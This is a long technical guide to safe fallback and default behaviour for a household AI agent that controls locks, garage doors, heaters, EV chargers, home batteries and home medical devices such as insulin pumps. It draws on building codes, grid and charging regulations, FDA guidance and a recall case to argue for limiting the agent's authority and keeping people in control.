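Shops, places of worship and some other public buildings are allowed to have a lock on the main door that needs a key from inside. iDigHardware (2025) lists the conditions, which include a sign stating that the door must stay unlocked while the space is occupied. A shop can meet that condition because it has to unlock the door to let customers in, but a family locks its door when everyone is inside and asleep.

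Old locks often stay in place for decades because new building codes usually don't apply to existing houses. Fire officer Havel warns in *Construction Concerns* that fumbling with several locks in darkness and smoke delays escape, and recommends a lock that opens when someone turns the inside knob. A smart lock with a good inside handle does little to speed escape if an old keyed deadbolt remains above it.

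The position in England is less clear for houses. NSI, which certifies British security companies, says building standards across the UK require doors on escape routes to open immediately and without a key. But a homeowner in the forum thread *Do building regs require a thumbturn on replacement front doorlock?* found no such requirement in the official guidance on escape from houses, and the building inspector who had insisted on keyless exit backed down. One inspector's opinion is weak evidence of what the rules require, and HM Government's *Approved Document B* (2026) sets out proposed amendments to the guidance. Whatever the law requires, a lock that meets the British standard BS 8621 is the safer choice, because it opens from inside with a handle or a small knob. Locks under BS 3621 need a key on both sides, according to BSI, the British standards body.

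### Lockouts, wandering and emergency access

If a lock is set to relock after 30 seconds, a resident who steps out in slippers to collect a parcel may be locked out in freezing weather. After someone opens the door from inside, the default should be to leave the bolt open until a person locks it or a scheduled bedtime check finds it unlocked. The override is a keypad on the lock that works without the network, plus a key kept outside the house, perhaps with a neighbor. Komando notes that many locks with dead batteries also accept power from a 9-volt battery held against their terminals, but the resident must be able to get that battery without entering the house.

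Automatic locking protects against people forgetting to lock the door, and it is reasonable if everyone who lives in the home can use the keypad. But a young child or a guest may not know the code, and the failed LockState update showed that a code alone is not a reliable way in.

A child or a person with dementia may open the door and wander off. Locking them in would prevent this but could kill them in a fire. By default, the door should still open from the inside, and a sensor on it should sound an alarm in the carer's room without using the internet. For small children, a higher latch can help. The ICC allows latches on pool gates up to 54 inches (137 cm) above the ground, instead of the usual 48, to keep them out of children's reach. Everyone else in the house must still be able to reach and open a higher latch on a front door.

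An alarm is weaker protection than a lock, because the carer may sleep through it or arrive too late. Some healthcare facilities lock patients in for their safety. iDigHardware explains that clinical staff must be able to unlock these doors in an evacuation, and that codes also require certain automatic releases. A home rarely has anyone awake all night to unlock the doors. If a family and its medical advisers decide that an alarm is not enough, they should ask the fire service about a supervised lock that releases when a smoke alarm sounds, the power fails or a carer presses a button. An agent should never decide on its own to lock someone in.

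Carers and ambulance crews may need to get in when a resident has fallen and cannot reach the door. The door should stay locked by default, and the override should be a key in a locked box outside, whose code the carer and the emergency services already have. Firefighters also use key boxes or force the door with tools, and iDigHardware points out that an electric strike changes little about how they get in. Anyone who learns the code can enter the house, so the household should change it whenever a carer stops working there. A chain on the inside could also keep the crew out, even with the right key.

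An agent can give a carer a temporary keypad code, provided that the lock stores the code and its expiry time. If the lock has to check the code with a server, the carer won't be able to get in during an internet outage.

### A garage door halfway down

A closing garage door can crush someone, so it opens by default when it hits an obstruction. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) requires US openers to start reversing the door within two seconds of contact. A backup timer reopens the door if it has not fully closed within 30 seconds.

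The opener must also check its obstruction sensor during each closing cycle. If the sensor is missing or faulty, a closing overhead door must open again, and an open one may come down no more than a foot (30 cm). As an alternative, the *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* in the Code of Federal Regulations lets the door close while someone in sight of it keeps pressing a button. An open garage makes theft easier, so the door between the garage and the house needs its own lock, with a working handle on the house side.

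If the agent loses contact while the door is closing, the opener can still finish closing it. The agent only needs to send a brief start signal, and the opener's safety functions do not depend on the agent. But if the agent repeats the signal because it received no confirmation, the door can stop or reverse.

CPSC also limits unattended closing. Before the door moves, a light must flash and an alarm must sound for at least five seconds, during which anyone can cancel the movement with a wall button, remote control or keypad. If an obstruction reverses the door, the system may try once more. If that attempt also fails, it must wait until a person uses one of those controls, so an agent cannot keep lowering the door onto a bicycle or a child. The rule prohibits unattended closing of one-piece and swinging doors.

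A power cut leaves a garage door wherever it was, because the opener needs power to reverse it. A red override handle disconnects the door from the motor and must work with no more than 50 pounds of force (223 newtons). Komando advises using it with the door closed, since a door with a broken spring can slam down. Anyone who has to release a half-open door should keep people out from under it, unless someone is already trapped.

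Some people cannot use the release handle on a garage door. Wildfires in Northern California killed 43 people in 2017, and at least five reportedly died because they could not drive out of their garages during power cuts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's *SB 969 (Dodd)* (2018). DASMA (2018), the garage-door manufacturers' association, noted reports that some elderly victims could not work the release or lift the door. California has required a backup battery in new openers since July 2019. The manufacturers objected that the law might lead people to expect a battery to save their lives. A household should therefore fit the battery but also plan an exit on foot.

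### When the agent is unsure

An agent that does not know who is at the door should keep the door locked, ask through the doorbell who is there, and alert a resident. A visitor who claims to be a paramedic may be lying, and a real ambulance crew can get in using the key box.

An agent should require much stronger evidence to unlock a door than to lock it, because letting in the wrong person may do irreversible harm. If admitting a burglar costs $5,000 and keeping a genuine visitor waiting costs $5, the agent should unlock only when the chance that the visitor is a burglar is below about 0.1%. A resident's confirmation is usually a better basis for that decision than the agent's own estimate.

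Suppose leaving the door unlocked overnight adds a one in 2,000 chance of the same burglary, an expected cost of $2.50. If locking someone out on a mild night costs $50, the agent should lock the door when the chance of a lockout is below 5%. If a lockout in freezing weather costs $5,000, the limit falls to 0.05%. These costs are guesses, but they show why a keypad matters, since with one a mistaken lockout delays a resident by only a few seconds.

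An agent that is unsure whether the house is empty can still lock an ordinary deadbolt, because anyone inside can open it by hand. Some British locks also have a secure mode that prevents exit. BSI restricts the standard for these locks, BS 10621, to dwellings with another escape route. Only a person leaving the house should be able to turn on the secure mode. The mode adds a little protection against burglary, but if an agent turned it on after wrongly concluding that the house was empty, someone could die in a fire.

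### A smoke alarm at three in the morning

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at three in the morning while two parents and a child are asleep. The internet is down, so the agent can't unlock the front door or call anyone. The door has a battery-powered deadbolt, and turning the inside handle retracts both the latch and the bolt.

The alarm wakes the parents, who take the child downstairs, turn the door handle and leave. The handle needs no app, code or key, and it works in a power cut. The parents call the fire service from outside on a mobile phone. If the agent had been the only way to open the door, they would have been trapped.

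A smoke alarm should not automatically unlock the door from outside. Most alarms have harmless causes, such as burnt toast, and the family can get out even when the door is locked from outside. But someone who lives alone and cannot reach the door might want the alarm to unlock it for neighbors and firefighters, through a local link that works without the internet.

Automatic locking becomes a hazard once the family is outside, because firefighters will lose time getting in if the door swings shut and the bolt extends after 30 seconds. The smoke alarm should suspend automatic locking through the same kind of local link. ICC similarly requires some electric locks in larger buildings to stay unlocked after a fire alarm until someone resets the alarm system.

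If the internet returns at 3:20, the agent may find that the door is unlocked and that a "lock at midnight" command never reached the lock. It should discard the command and not operate the lock until a resident confirms that everyone is safe and the firefighters have finished.

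## Defaults for household electricity

Electrical equipment needs different defaults, depending on what an unplanned stop or start would do. If every appliance switched off when the agent went offline, the hob would be safe, but the freezer would thaw and the car would have no charge in the morning.

| Type of load | Agent or network lost | Power returns after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to start unattended (hob, portable heater) | Off when the current timed command ends | Off until someone in the room restarts it |
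| Costly to stop (freezer, sump pump) | On | On at once |
| Dangerous to stop (breathing equipment) | On, with no switch the agent can reach | On, with its own battery covering the gap |
| Safe to delay (car charger, water heater) | Stored schedule or reduced power | Resumes after a short random delay |

Some equipment is dangerous both to start unattended and to stop. A portable heater in a frail person's bedroom is one example, so the household should replace it with a fixed heater.

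### Heaters, hobs and freezers

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) allows a remote command to turn a cooktop off but never on. An agent that wrongly detects an empty kitchen can interrupt cooking, but it can't start a fire by heating a forgotten pan. A smart plug can bypass this protection, because a portable hotplate with its mechanical knob left on heats up whenever the plug supplies power.

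Matter has a command that turns a heater on for a limited time. The time is a 16-bit number of tenths of a second, so each command lasts at most about 1 hour 49 minutes. According to Matter.js, open-source software that reproduces the standard's definitions, each new command updates the time, so the heater stays on only while the agent keeps renewing the command. The sender can also mark the command so that only heaters that are already on accept it. If the hub adds that mark to every timed command and blocks the ordinary "on" command, the agent can extend the heating but not start it.

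The definitions include no matching command to turn a device off for a limited time. An agent that switches off a freezer for an hour when electricity is expensive has to send a second command to restart it, and if the connection fails before then, the freezer stays off. Switching off a freezer that draws 50 watts on average would save less than two cents in that hour. If the freezer holds $300 of food, the agent would have to do this successfully about 17,000 times for every failure that spoils the food to break even, so it should have no control over the freezer's power.

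### When the power returns

Matter also has a power-up setting with four choices: off, on, the previous state, or the opposite of the previous state. If nobody has chosen one, the device returns to its previous state, according to Google's developer documentation.

Returning to the previous state after a power cut is a poor default for a heater. Suppose the power fails while a heater is running, and the family goes out to eat. When the power returns, the heater starts in an empty room, possibly with washing that someone hung over it while it was cold. A heater's plug should be set to "off" and a freezer's to "on". Switching to the opposite of the previous state is wrong for both, since it would start a heater that had been off and stop a freezer that had been running.

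A plug that loses its hub but still has power stays as it was, regardless of the setting. A device that restarts after a software update also returns to its previous state, whatever the setting. The setting belongs to an optional part of the standard called "Lighting", so some devices lack it, and others may accept it but not apply it. Owners can check whether a device applies it by switching the circuit off and on again.

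### Charging a car overnight

Charging an electric car can be delayed, but usually not beyond the morning. Suppose the charger loses contact with the agent at 23:00, and the car needs 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by 07:00. The table shows what different fallback settings would deliver. The distances are based on an estimate by the German energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), that two hours of charging at 4.2 kilowatts is usually enough to drive 50 kilometers.

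| Fallback | Power | Energy available by 07:00 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 kW | 0 kWh | 0 km |
| 6 amps on one phase | 1.4 kW | 11 kWh | 65 km |
| 4.2 kilowatts | 4.2 kW | 34 kWh | 200 km |
| 32 amps on one phase | 7.4 kW | 59 kWh | 350 km |

Charging at the 6-amp fallback would leave the car far short of the range it needs for the 180 kilometers this household has planned. Holding the last state would be as bad as defaulting to zero amps if the agent had paused charging to wait for cheaper electricity.

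The lowest fallback charging rate that works is the energy needed divided by the time available. For 30 kWh over eight hours, that is 3.75 kilowatts. If charging wastes a tenth of the electricity, the charger has to draw about 33 kWh, so 4.2 kilowatts is only just enough.

The answer also depends on when contact fails. If the agent is waiting for a cheap tariff that starts at 02:00 and loses contact at 01:00 with nothing charged, six hours at 4.2 kilowatts adds only 25 kWh. Before it waits, the agent should store its whole plan in the charger, including the start time, power and deadline, so that the charger can carry it out alone.

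The house wiring limits how high the fallback current can be. Many chargers rely on the hub to reduce their current when other appliances are running, and a charger that has lost contact with the hub can't detect how much those appliances are drawing. If the main fuse allows 60 amps, and the heat pump, cooker and water heater can together take 45, the fallback must be no more than 15 amps. That gives 28 kWh by morning, which is slightly too little. A current sensor at the main fuse, wired directly to the charger, would let it use more power whenever the other appliances are off.

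### Germany's 4.2-kilowatt limit

The figure of 4.2 kilowatts comes from rules that the Bundesnetzagentur made under section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act. Since January 2024, network operators may no longer refuse to connect a new car charger or heat pump on the grounds that it might overload the local grid. In return, they may reduce the device's power to 4.2 kilowatts while there is an acute threat of damage to the grid or overload. They may not cut it off, and the limit doesn't affect ordinary household electricity. Owners get a discount on their network charges, worth €110 to €190 a year under the simplest option.

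A network operator can't send a limit to a charger that is offline, so some makers store one in advance. The charger maker Charge Amps tells installers to set the maximum offline current to match the section 14a limit, usually about 4.2 kilowatts. Its example of 7 amps per phase exceeds that limit on three phases, at 4.8 kilowatts, while 6 amps stays within it at 4.1. The operator's control box can also send the home's energy manager a failsafe limit in advance, according to *Festlegungsverfahren zur Integration von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen*, a technical note from the solar equipment maker SMA.

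A household with several large devices can choose a single limit for all of them and let its energy manager divide the power. According to *§ 14a EnWG & SteuVE*, from the open-source energy manager evcc, the limit is the number of devices times 4.2 kilowatts, times a factor that allows for the devices not all running at once. In its example, four devices with a factor of 0.8 share 13.44 kilowatts, or 3.36 each if the manager splits the power equally. A three-phase charger needs at least 4.1 kilowatts to run at 6 amps, so an equal split would stop the car from charging even though the network operator had obeyed the ban on cutting devices off.

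Kraft explains in *§14a EnWG compliance for HEMS systems* that gridX's energy manager can pass a power limit to a heat pump that uses EEBUS, and the pump then reduces its own power. If a pump uses a simpler interface called SG Ready, the manager responds to any limit by stopping the pump completely.

### British rules for chargers that lose contact

The *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require private chargers in Great Britain to remain "capable of charging an electric vehicle" when they lose their network connection. Guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), confirms that the rules don't specify anything else about how a charger should behave offline. A fallback of 6 amps would therefore comply, although it would leave the car in the example 19 kWh short. A fallback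 of zero would probably break the rules unless the owner could start charging by hand.

Another part of the regulations offers a better default. Most new chargers must come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., which the owner can change or remove. A charger that kept to such hours while offline could start at 11 p.m. and, at 7.4 kW, deliver the 30 kWh soon after 3 a.m. The regulations don't require chargers to follow the preset hours while offline, so a buyer has to ask the manufacturer whether a particular model does.

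Chargers must also wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change power, unless the owner cancels the delay. After a power cut, this prevents the cars in a street from all drawing full power at once.

The UK government's draft replacement, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would extend the offline requirement to electric heating and home batteries. Devices would have to notify the user if they failed to do their main job, so the driver in the example might find out in time to fix the charger. They would also have to override any signal that put people or property at risk. That might protect a frail person from a command to stop the heating, but only if the heat pump could detect that the person was there.

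### How much charge a battery should keep

An agent can earn money with a home battery by charging it when electricity is cheap and selling the stored electricity when prices are high. Each sale leaves less charge for a power cut.

Suppose a household wants to keep its fridge, lights, router and heating controls running through a 12-hour power cut. At an average of 200 watts, they need 2.4 kWh, so the battery must store about 2.7 kWh to cover losses. Selling this reserve at a profit of $0.25 per kWh earns $0.67 a day. If a cut with an empty battery would cost the household $150 in spoiled food and a night without heating, selling is worthwhile if the chance of a cut that day is below about 0.45%. One such cut every two years is a daily chance of 0.14%, so the agent is right to sell on an ordinary day. If a storm raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss is $7.50, and the agent should keep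 the reserve.

Applying the same reasoning would be reckless in a home where a power cut could endanger someone's health. In such a home, a person should set a minimum charge in the battery's own controller that the agent can raise but not lower. In any home, the controller should keep the full reserve while the agent is out of contact, because nothing else in the house may be checking the weather forecast. If the agent has already sold some of that reserve, the controller should recharge the battery to the full reserve when electricity is cheap.

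A battery reserve may not keep a house running through a power cut. A heat pump that draws 1.5 kW would use 18 kWh in 12 hours, more than many home batteries hold. Many batteries also shut down during a power cut unless the installer has added a backup switch. Matter's category for home batteries excludes those meant as an uninterruptible supply for particular appliances, so a Matter label doesn't show that a battery can run the house without the grid.

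### A battery left discharging

Suppose the agent starts selling 5 kilowatts at six in the evening from a battery holding 8 kWh, plans to stop at seven, and stops responding at 6:20. If the battery holds its last state, it keeps selling and is empty by 7:36, whereas a command that expires at seven leaves 3 kWh, just above the reserve.

After that, the battery should supply only the household's own needs, stop discharging at the reserve and charge from any spare solar power. This requires a working meter at the grid connection to measure whether power is flowing into the house or out to the grid. Without one, the battery should stop charging and discharging. The house then buys all its electricity from the grid, which costs $1.40 over a four-hour evening if it uses 1 kilowatt at $0.35 per kWh.

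The British draft rules do not specify how much charge a battery should keep in reserve. They require a battery to remain able to charge, store and discharge when it is offline, and to have default hours outside peak times for both importing and exporting electricity. Read literally, the second requirement would make the battery discharge by default when electricity is least needed, so a designer should apply the default hours only to charging from the grid.

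### The grid or the household

A limit on a car charger mostly benefits other people. The case for it is strongest when many homes lose contact at once, as in a cloud outage. If 10,000 chargers fell back to full power at 23:00, they could add 74 megawatts of demand within minutes. Limited to 6 amps, they would add 14 megawatts. An overload that cut off a street would stop the freezers and breathing equipment of neighbors who don't own a car. In return for accepting a limit, German owners get a discount and a right to connect.

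The Bundesnetzagentur lets network operators intervene only when overload is imminent, and expects this to be rare. An offline limit, by contrast, applies whenever the connection is down, even when the grid has plenty of capacity, so a household with a broken router could be limited for weeks. Network operators also have to publish their interventions and take them into account when they plan new cables, but a limit caused by a broken connection presumably doesn't appear in those records.

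The grid's needs should take priority over charging a car, because 4.2 kilowatts is enough for most nights. That priority is harder to justify for a heat pump that stops completely, because a leaky house can soon get too cold for a frail person. A household with a frail member should choose a heat pump that can reduce its power instead of stopping.

The two countries also differ on whether users can override the grid. British owners can override a request to help the grid, while users of gridX's German system can change the charging mode during a reduction but cannot remove the limit. An override protects the household, but it is safe for the grid only if few people use it at once. An agent should leave that decision to a person, because thousands of copies of the same agent might all override on the same cold evening.

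The company behind the agent may have its own interests, for example if it sells control of its customers' batteries to network operators. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) will require companies that control household loads in this way to have a license from March 2028. The government plans to exempt control that serves only the consumer.

Households may also have unknowingly chosen settings that work against them during a grid limit. Kraft explains that when several devices share a limit, gridX's energy manager first restricts the one with the lowest priority for spare solar power. If someone ranked the car above the heat pump in summer to use the afternoon sun, the heating will also be restricted before the car on a winter night. The priority during a grid limit should be a separate setting, with heating first by default.

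## Defaults for medical devices at home

A car charger can usually stop for an hour without harm, but many medical devices can't. If an insulin pump stops, its user may become seriously ill within hours, and someone who depends on a ventilator may survive only minutes without it. Continuing isn't always safe either, because a dose that was right an hour ago may now be too high. Insulin pumps are the most useful example for a designer, because many already switch from an algorithm to a preset program when a sensor loses contact.

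### How automated insulin delivery works

Insulin lowers glucose (sugar) in the blood, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it. In an automated insulin system, a sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, an algorithm predicts future levels and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin through the skin. Most systems adjust the steady background flow, called basal insulin, every five minutes. Users generally still have to request a larger dose, called a bolus, when they eat.

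Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, a blood glucose level below about 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also be fatal.

The pump is the local controller. In MiniMed's Flex system, for example, the algorithm runs on the pump and receives readings directly from the sensor. The phone app displays the data and lets the user give commands, but the pump can calculate each dose without it.

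### Holding the rate and stopping it

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not dosing advice. Suppose 0.8 units of insulin an hour keeps a person's glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The algorithm has raised delivery to 2.0 units an hour because glucose was rising. The pump then loses contact, and glucose stops rising soon afterwards. The table compares what the pump could do over the next six hours.

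| Pump's response | Insulin compared with 0.8 units an hour | Effect on glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 2.0 units an hour | 7.2 units too much | Falls by 360 mg/dL |
| Returns to 0.8 after 30 minutes | 0.6 units too much | Falls by 30 mg/dL |
| Stops for one hour, then returns to 0.8 | 0.8 units too little | Rises by 40 mg/dL |
| Stops for all six hours | 4.8 units too little | Rises by 240 mg/dL |

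Holding the last rate could kill, because a fall of 360 mg/dL is more than most people's entire glucose level. Only 2.2 extra units would lower a person's glucose from 180 mg/dL to 70, and the pump would deliver them in 1 hour 50 minutes. Insulin keeps working for hours after it enters the body, so glucose might still look normal after the pump had delivered a dangerous amount, and the grace period therefore ends before any symptoms appear.

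Stopping insulin delivery for six hours is also dangerous. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, so little remains in reserve once delivery ends, and the table's simple arithmetic omits the risk of ketoacidosis. A short stop does much less harm and is the right response when glucose is already low. Both a raised rate and a stop should therefore be time-limited commands, after which the pump returns to a modest basal rate.

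### What pumps do when sensor readings stop

Current pumps mostly follow this pattern. The US association of diabetes educators (ADCES, 2026) compared five automated systems, including what each does without sensor data.

| System | Delivery without sensor readings | How long this lasts | How automation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | A fixed rate based on the user's history | Up to 4 hours, then the user's programmed rates | The user enters a fingerstick reading |
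| Omnipod 5 | A basal rate that ignores glucose, after 20 minutes | Until readings return | Automatically |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | The user's programmed rates, after 20 minutes | Until readings return | Automatically |
| twiist | The user's programmed rates, within 30 minutes | Until readings return | Automatically |
| iLet | Automated doses based on fingerstick readings that the user enters | Up to 72 hours, then no insulin | When the sensor reconnects |

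Omnipod 5, an insulin pump worn on the skin, has the most detailed rules. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), every five minutes the pump compares the rate the user has programmed for that time of day with the rate the algorithm has learned from recent use, and delivers the lower of the two. The learned rate limits the harm if the programmed rate is out of date and too high, but the rule does not protect against a rate that is too low.

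If the Omnipod's algorithm had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, the pause lasts at most an hour in total, and then the lower basal rate begins. In the example, an hour's pause would raise glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the algorithm had raised the rate instead, even a pump that held it for the full 20 minutes would deliver only 0.4 extra units.

After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod app's home screen shows "Limited", but the alarm for missing readings doesn't sound until an hour has passed. It then repeats every 15 minutes until someone acknowledges it. The delay prevents a false alarm each time the user rolls over in bed and blocks the signal, and the fallback rate makes the delay reasonably safe.

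MiniMed's Flex pump alerts the user after 30 minutes without sensor readings and shows a countdown to the end of its fixed rate, which lasts up to four hours. The older MiniMed 770G switched to the programmed rates after 90 minutes, according to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*. Four hours is shorter than a night's sleep, so if the sensor fails at midnight and nobody wakes, the pump will be running on its programmed rates by morning. It will stay on them until the user enters a fingerstick reading. This is less convenient than an automatic return, but the reading checks the sensor before the algorithm relies on it again.

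The iLet is the exception because it eventually defaults to "off". It needs only the user's weight to start and has no programmed basal rates. The user therefore has fewer settings to get wrong, but the pump has no program to fall back on. Beta Bionics' *Patient Success Worksheet*, an older user guide, tells new users to enter a fingerstick reading every hour while the sensor is out, and warns that dosing stops if they don't respond within an hour of an alert. After the first week, readings are due every four hours. A user who lives alone and sleeps heavily could therefore stop receiving insulin overnight. ADCES advises iLet users to have another way of taking insulin ready in case the sensor is out for more than 72 hours.

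### Wrong readings and blocked tubes

A wrong sensor reading is harder to handle than a missing one, because a timeout doesn't help when readings are still arriving. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm keeps giving insulin to a person who doesn't need it, and if it reads too low, the algorithm may withhold insulin for hours. Insulet warns that either error can be fatal.

Pumps monitor their own insulin delivery for signs of this. MiniMed's Flex pump prompts the user for a fingerstick reading after seven hours at its maximum automated rate, or after three or six hours at its minimum, depending on the circumstances. The Omnipod sounds an alarm if a long pause or a long period at maximum delivery has had little effect on glucose. After a long pause, it also switches to its limited state until the user responds. According to ADCES, it stays in automated mode after prolonged maximum delivery,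 so protection from an overdose depends on someone checking the sensor.

A blocked tube creates the opposite problem, since the pump records insulin as delivered when none has reached the body. MiniMed clamped the tube to test how long the alarm would take. At 1 unit an hour it typically took 1 hour 52 minutes, but at 0.05 units an hour it took almost 43 hours. The alarm depends on pressure building up behind the blockage, which takes about two units of insulin at either rate. At the 0.8 units an hour in the example, the alarm would take around two and a half hours.

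A low fallback rate therefore reduces the risk of an overdose but makes a blockage harder to detect. Clearing the blockage is also risky because the trapped insulin enters the body at once. In MiniMed's tests, the trapped insulin averaged 0.97 units, enough to lower glucose by almost 50 mg/dL in the example.

### The FDA's guidance on fallback modes

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, including insulin pumps and some ventilators. The guidance sets out what the regulator expects of these devices, but it is not legally binding.

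The guidance follows the international standard IEC 60601-1-10 in defining a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's clause on fallback modes, but it doesn't prescribe one state for every device, because a safe response depends on the patient and the setting. In the FDA's example, a drug pump whose sensor has become disconnected can continue at a predetermined rate while it notifies the user.

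Much of the guidance concerns the person who has to take over. A device in its fallback mode should not obstruct them, and the manufacturer should allow for their reaction time and training. That person also needs to know why the device changed modes, how much of the drug it has delivered and how to fix the problem. The FDA expects manufacturers to test whether users can do what the fallback requires. A device might fail that test if a parent woken by its alarm at 3 a.m. has to complete four steps on a small screen.

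A device also needs information when it returns to automatic control. The FDA recommends that it prompt the user for any treatment they gave in the meantime. Suppose a pump fails and its user injects four units of insulin by syringe. MiniMed's pump doesn't count injected insulin, so its algorithm could soon deliver more for the same high reading. MiniMed tells users to ask a health professional how long to wait before turning automation back on.

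The FDA also recommends limits on what the algorithm can deliver, including a limit on the total dose, counting earlier doses the body hasn't yet responded to. Some devices need a minimum as well. A machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas, for instance, should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

### A phone app that drained pump batteries

None of these fallbacks works if the pump has no power. On February 12, 2024, the pump maker Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash, be restarted automatically by the phone's operating system, and crash again. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, each cycle added Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery, and the pump stopped delivering insulin when the battery ran out.

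The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the FDA gave it its most serious classification. By April 15, 2024, there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. That is about one reported injury for every 380 devices, although some injuries probably went unreported.

Tandem began the recall on March 18 and told customers to install version 2.7.1, but in August it warned that batteries could still run down early with that version. It released version 2.8.2 on August 20. In October it asked customers to uninstall and reinstall 2.8.2, according to the FDA's recall database.

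The app mainly displayed information and had limited control of the pump. It did harm by draining the pump's battery, without ever sending a wrong dose. A household agent that only reads data could drain it too. If the agent requested a reading from the pump every 10 seconds, it would make 8,640 requests a day, although the sensor produces only about 288 readings. The agent should instead use data that the manufacturer's app or server has already collected, and the pump should reject excessive requests from any source.

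### Ventilators and oxygen concentrators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who can't breathe well enough alone. An oxygen concentrator extracts oxygen from the air in the room. Both should keep running on the settings a clinician chose if the agent or the network fails. But if the tube comes off, the ventilator would pump air into the room, and the concentrator would release oxygen that makes bedding burn more easily. Both devices therefore also need an alarm that someone will hear and a person who can reconnect the tube.

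They also need backup power, because no default setting can make a ventilator safe once its battery is empty. The backup must last longer than a person needs to respond. Suppose a carer might take 20 minutes to notice a call, 40 minutes to drive over and 10 minutes to connect other equipment. That adds up to 70 minutes, so a one-hour battery would run out too soon, and two hours is a more sensible minimum. If the patient could survive only a few minutes without the ventilator, someone trained to help must be in the house in case the battery fails.

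A household that relies on an oxygen concentrator has to plan for much more stored energy in a long power cut. In the earlier home-battery example, a 12-hour power cut took about 2.7 kWh. A concentrator that draws 300 watts would raise this to about 6.7 kWh. An oxygen cylinder is a useful second backup because it needs no electricity. One that holds 680 liters of oxygen would last 5 hours 40 minutes at 2 liters a minute. The patient's clinical team should confirm the flow rate and how long the supply must last.

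Automatic adjustment can also hide a problem. Some oxygen devices increase the supply when the level of oxygen in the blood falls. If the patient's lungs are getting worse, the device can keep the level normal, and the alarm silent, until it can't supply any more. The FDA therefore recommends showing current and past treatment levels, and giving a warning if the device stays at its maximum for longer than expected. A rising oxygen supply is a reason to call the clinical team even when the blood reading looks fine.

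### What a household agent should be allowed to do

A general household agent should be allowed to observe medical devices, alert people and protect the power supply, but not to change a treatment. Manufacturers already offer relatives this kind of access. For example, MiniMed's Share app lets a care partner see a patient's data and receive selected alerts, but MiniMed says treatment decisions should be based on the main display.

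An agent could make those alerts more effective. If an alarm for missing glucose readings goes unanswered for 15 minutes at night, the agent can turn on the bedroom lights, then call a parent or neighbor. It can warn the user at bedtime that the pump's battery won't last until morning. It can also track expiry dates in the emergency kit that MiniMed recommends, which may include a syringe, spare insulin and fast-acting glucose.

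The agent must check how old each reading is before reporting that all is well. On the Flex system, the alert for lost communication between phone and pump is off by default, so a household that uses an agent should turn it on. The agent must not interfere with alarms. If it silences the phone every night at ten, it could mute a low-glucose warning unless the app has permission to override the quiet setting. The agent should not install updates to the pump's app or the phone's operating system while the user is asleep.

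The agent should not be able to turn off any equipment that is dangerous to stop, so it should have no switch for the sockets that supply these devices, including a pump's charger. It can still monitor the sockets, tell someone if the power fails and raise the home battery's reserve before a storm.

There is a serious case for giving the agent more control, since automated insulin pumps have already helped many people with diabetes. In Insulet's three-month study of 240 people, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% for children and from 64.7% to 73.9% for adolescents and adults. The study had no control group, so it may overstate the improvement. A household agent might also have information that the pump lacks, for example that the user has gone for a run or is too ill to eat.

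Insulet tested a specific algorithm with built-in dose limits, and the results don't carry over to a language model that also manages the lights. An agent that adjusted insulin would be a second controller acting on the same body. Suppose glucose is 100 mg/dL too high, and the pump's algorithm and the agent each order the two units needed to correct it. The person gets four units, and glucose falls by 200 mg/dL. The FDA recommends that manufacturers study such interactions before two control systems treat the same patient.

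A command that looks cautious can also be dangerous. The Omnipod has an exercise setting that reduces insulin for 1 to 24 hours and then ends automatically. An agent that kept renewing it for someone resting at home could leave them short of insulin for days. The agent can suggest the setting when the calendar shows a run, but the user should turn it on in the Omnipod app.

The hardest case is a person who lives alone, has dangerously low glucose and doesn't answer. Forbidding the agent to stop the insulin pump usually makes little difference here, because an automated pump with a working sensor will normally have paused insulin already, and stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body. The person needs someone to give them glucose or glucagon, a drug that raises blood sugar. The agent can help most by calling an ambulance and a neighbor with a key, and by telling them where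 to find the emergency kit.

It could become reasonable to give the agent more authority if a manufacturer built a narrow permission into the pump and tested it with the agent. MiniMed designed the Flex pump to accept commands from compatible dosing software, so a technical means of control exists. The pump would have to enforce the permission's limits itself, including a cap on repeated commands. Each new version of the agent's model would need testing before it received the same permission.

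## What the agent should do when it is uncertain

Most of the uncertainty an agent faces in a home is less urgent than an unanswered low-glucose alarm, and an agent that is still connected can often resolve it without falling back on a default state. The right response depends on what the agent is uncertain about.

| Doubt | Example | First response | If the doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person meant | "Turn on the heater" in a room with two heaters | Check which one is already on | Ask which one |
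| What state the home is in | Two sensors in a bedroom read 12 and 19°C | Read both again and check a third | Use a default that is safe for either reading, and ask someone to look |
| What an action will do | A radiator valve may be stuck | Open it for ten minutes and see whether the room warms | Undo the step and go to the default |
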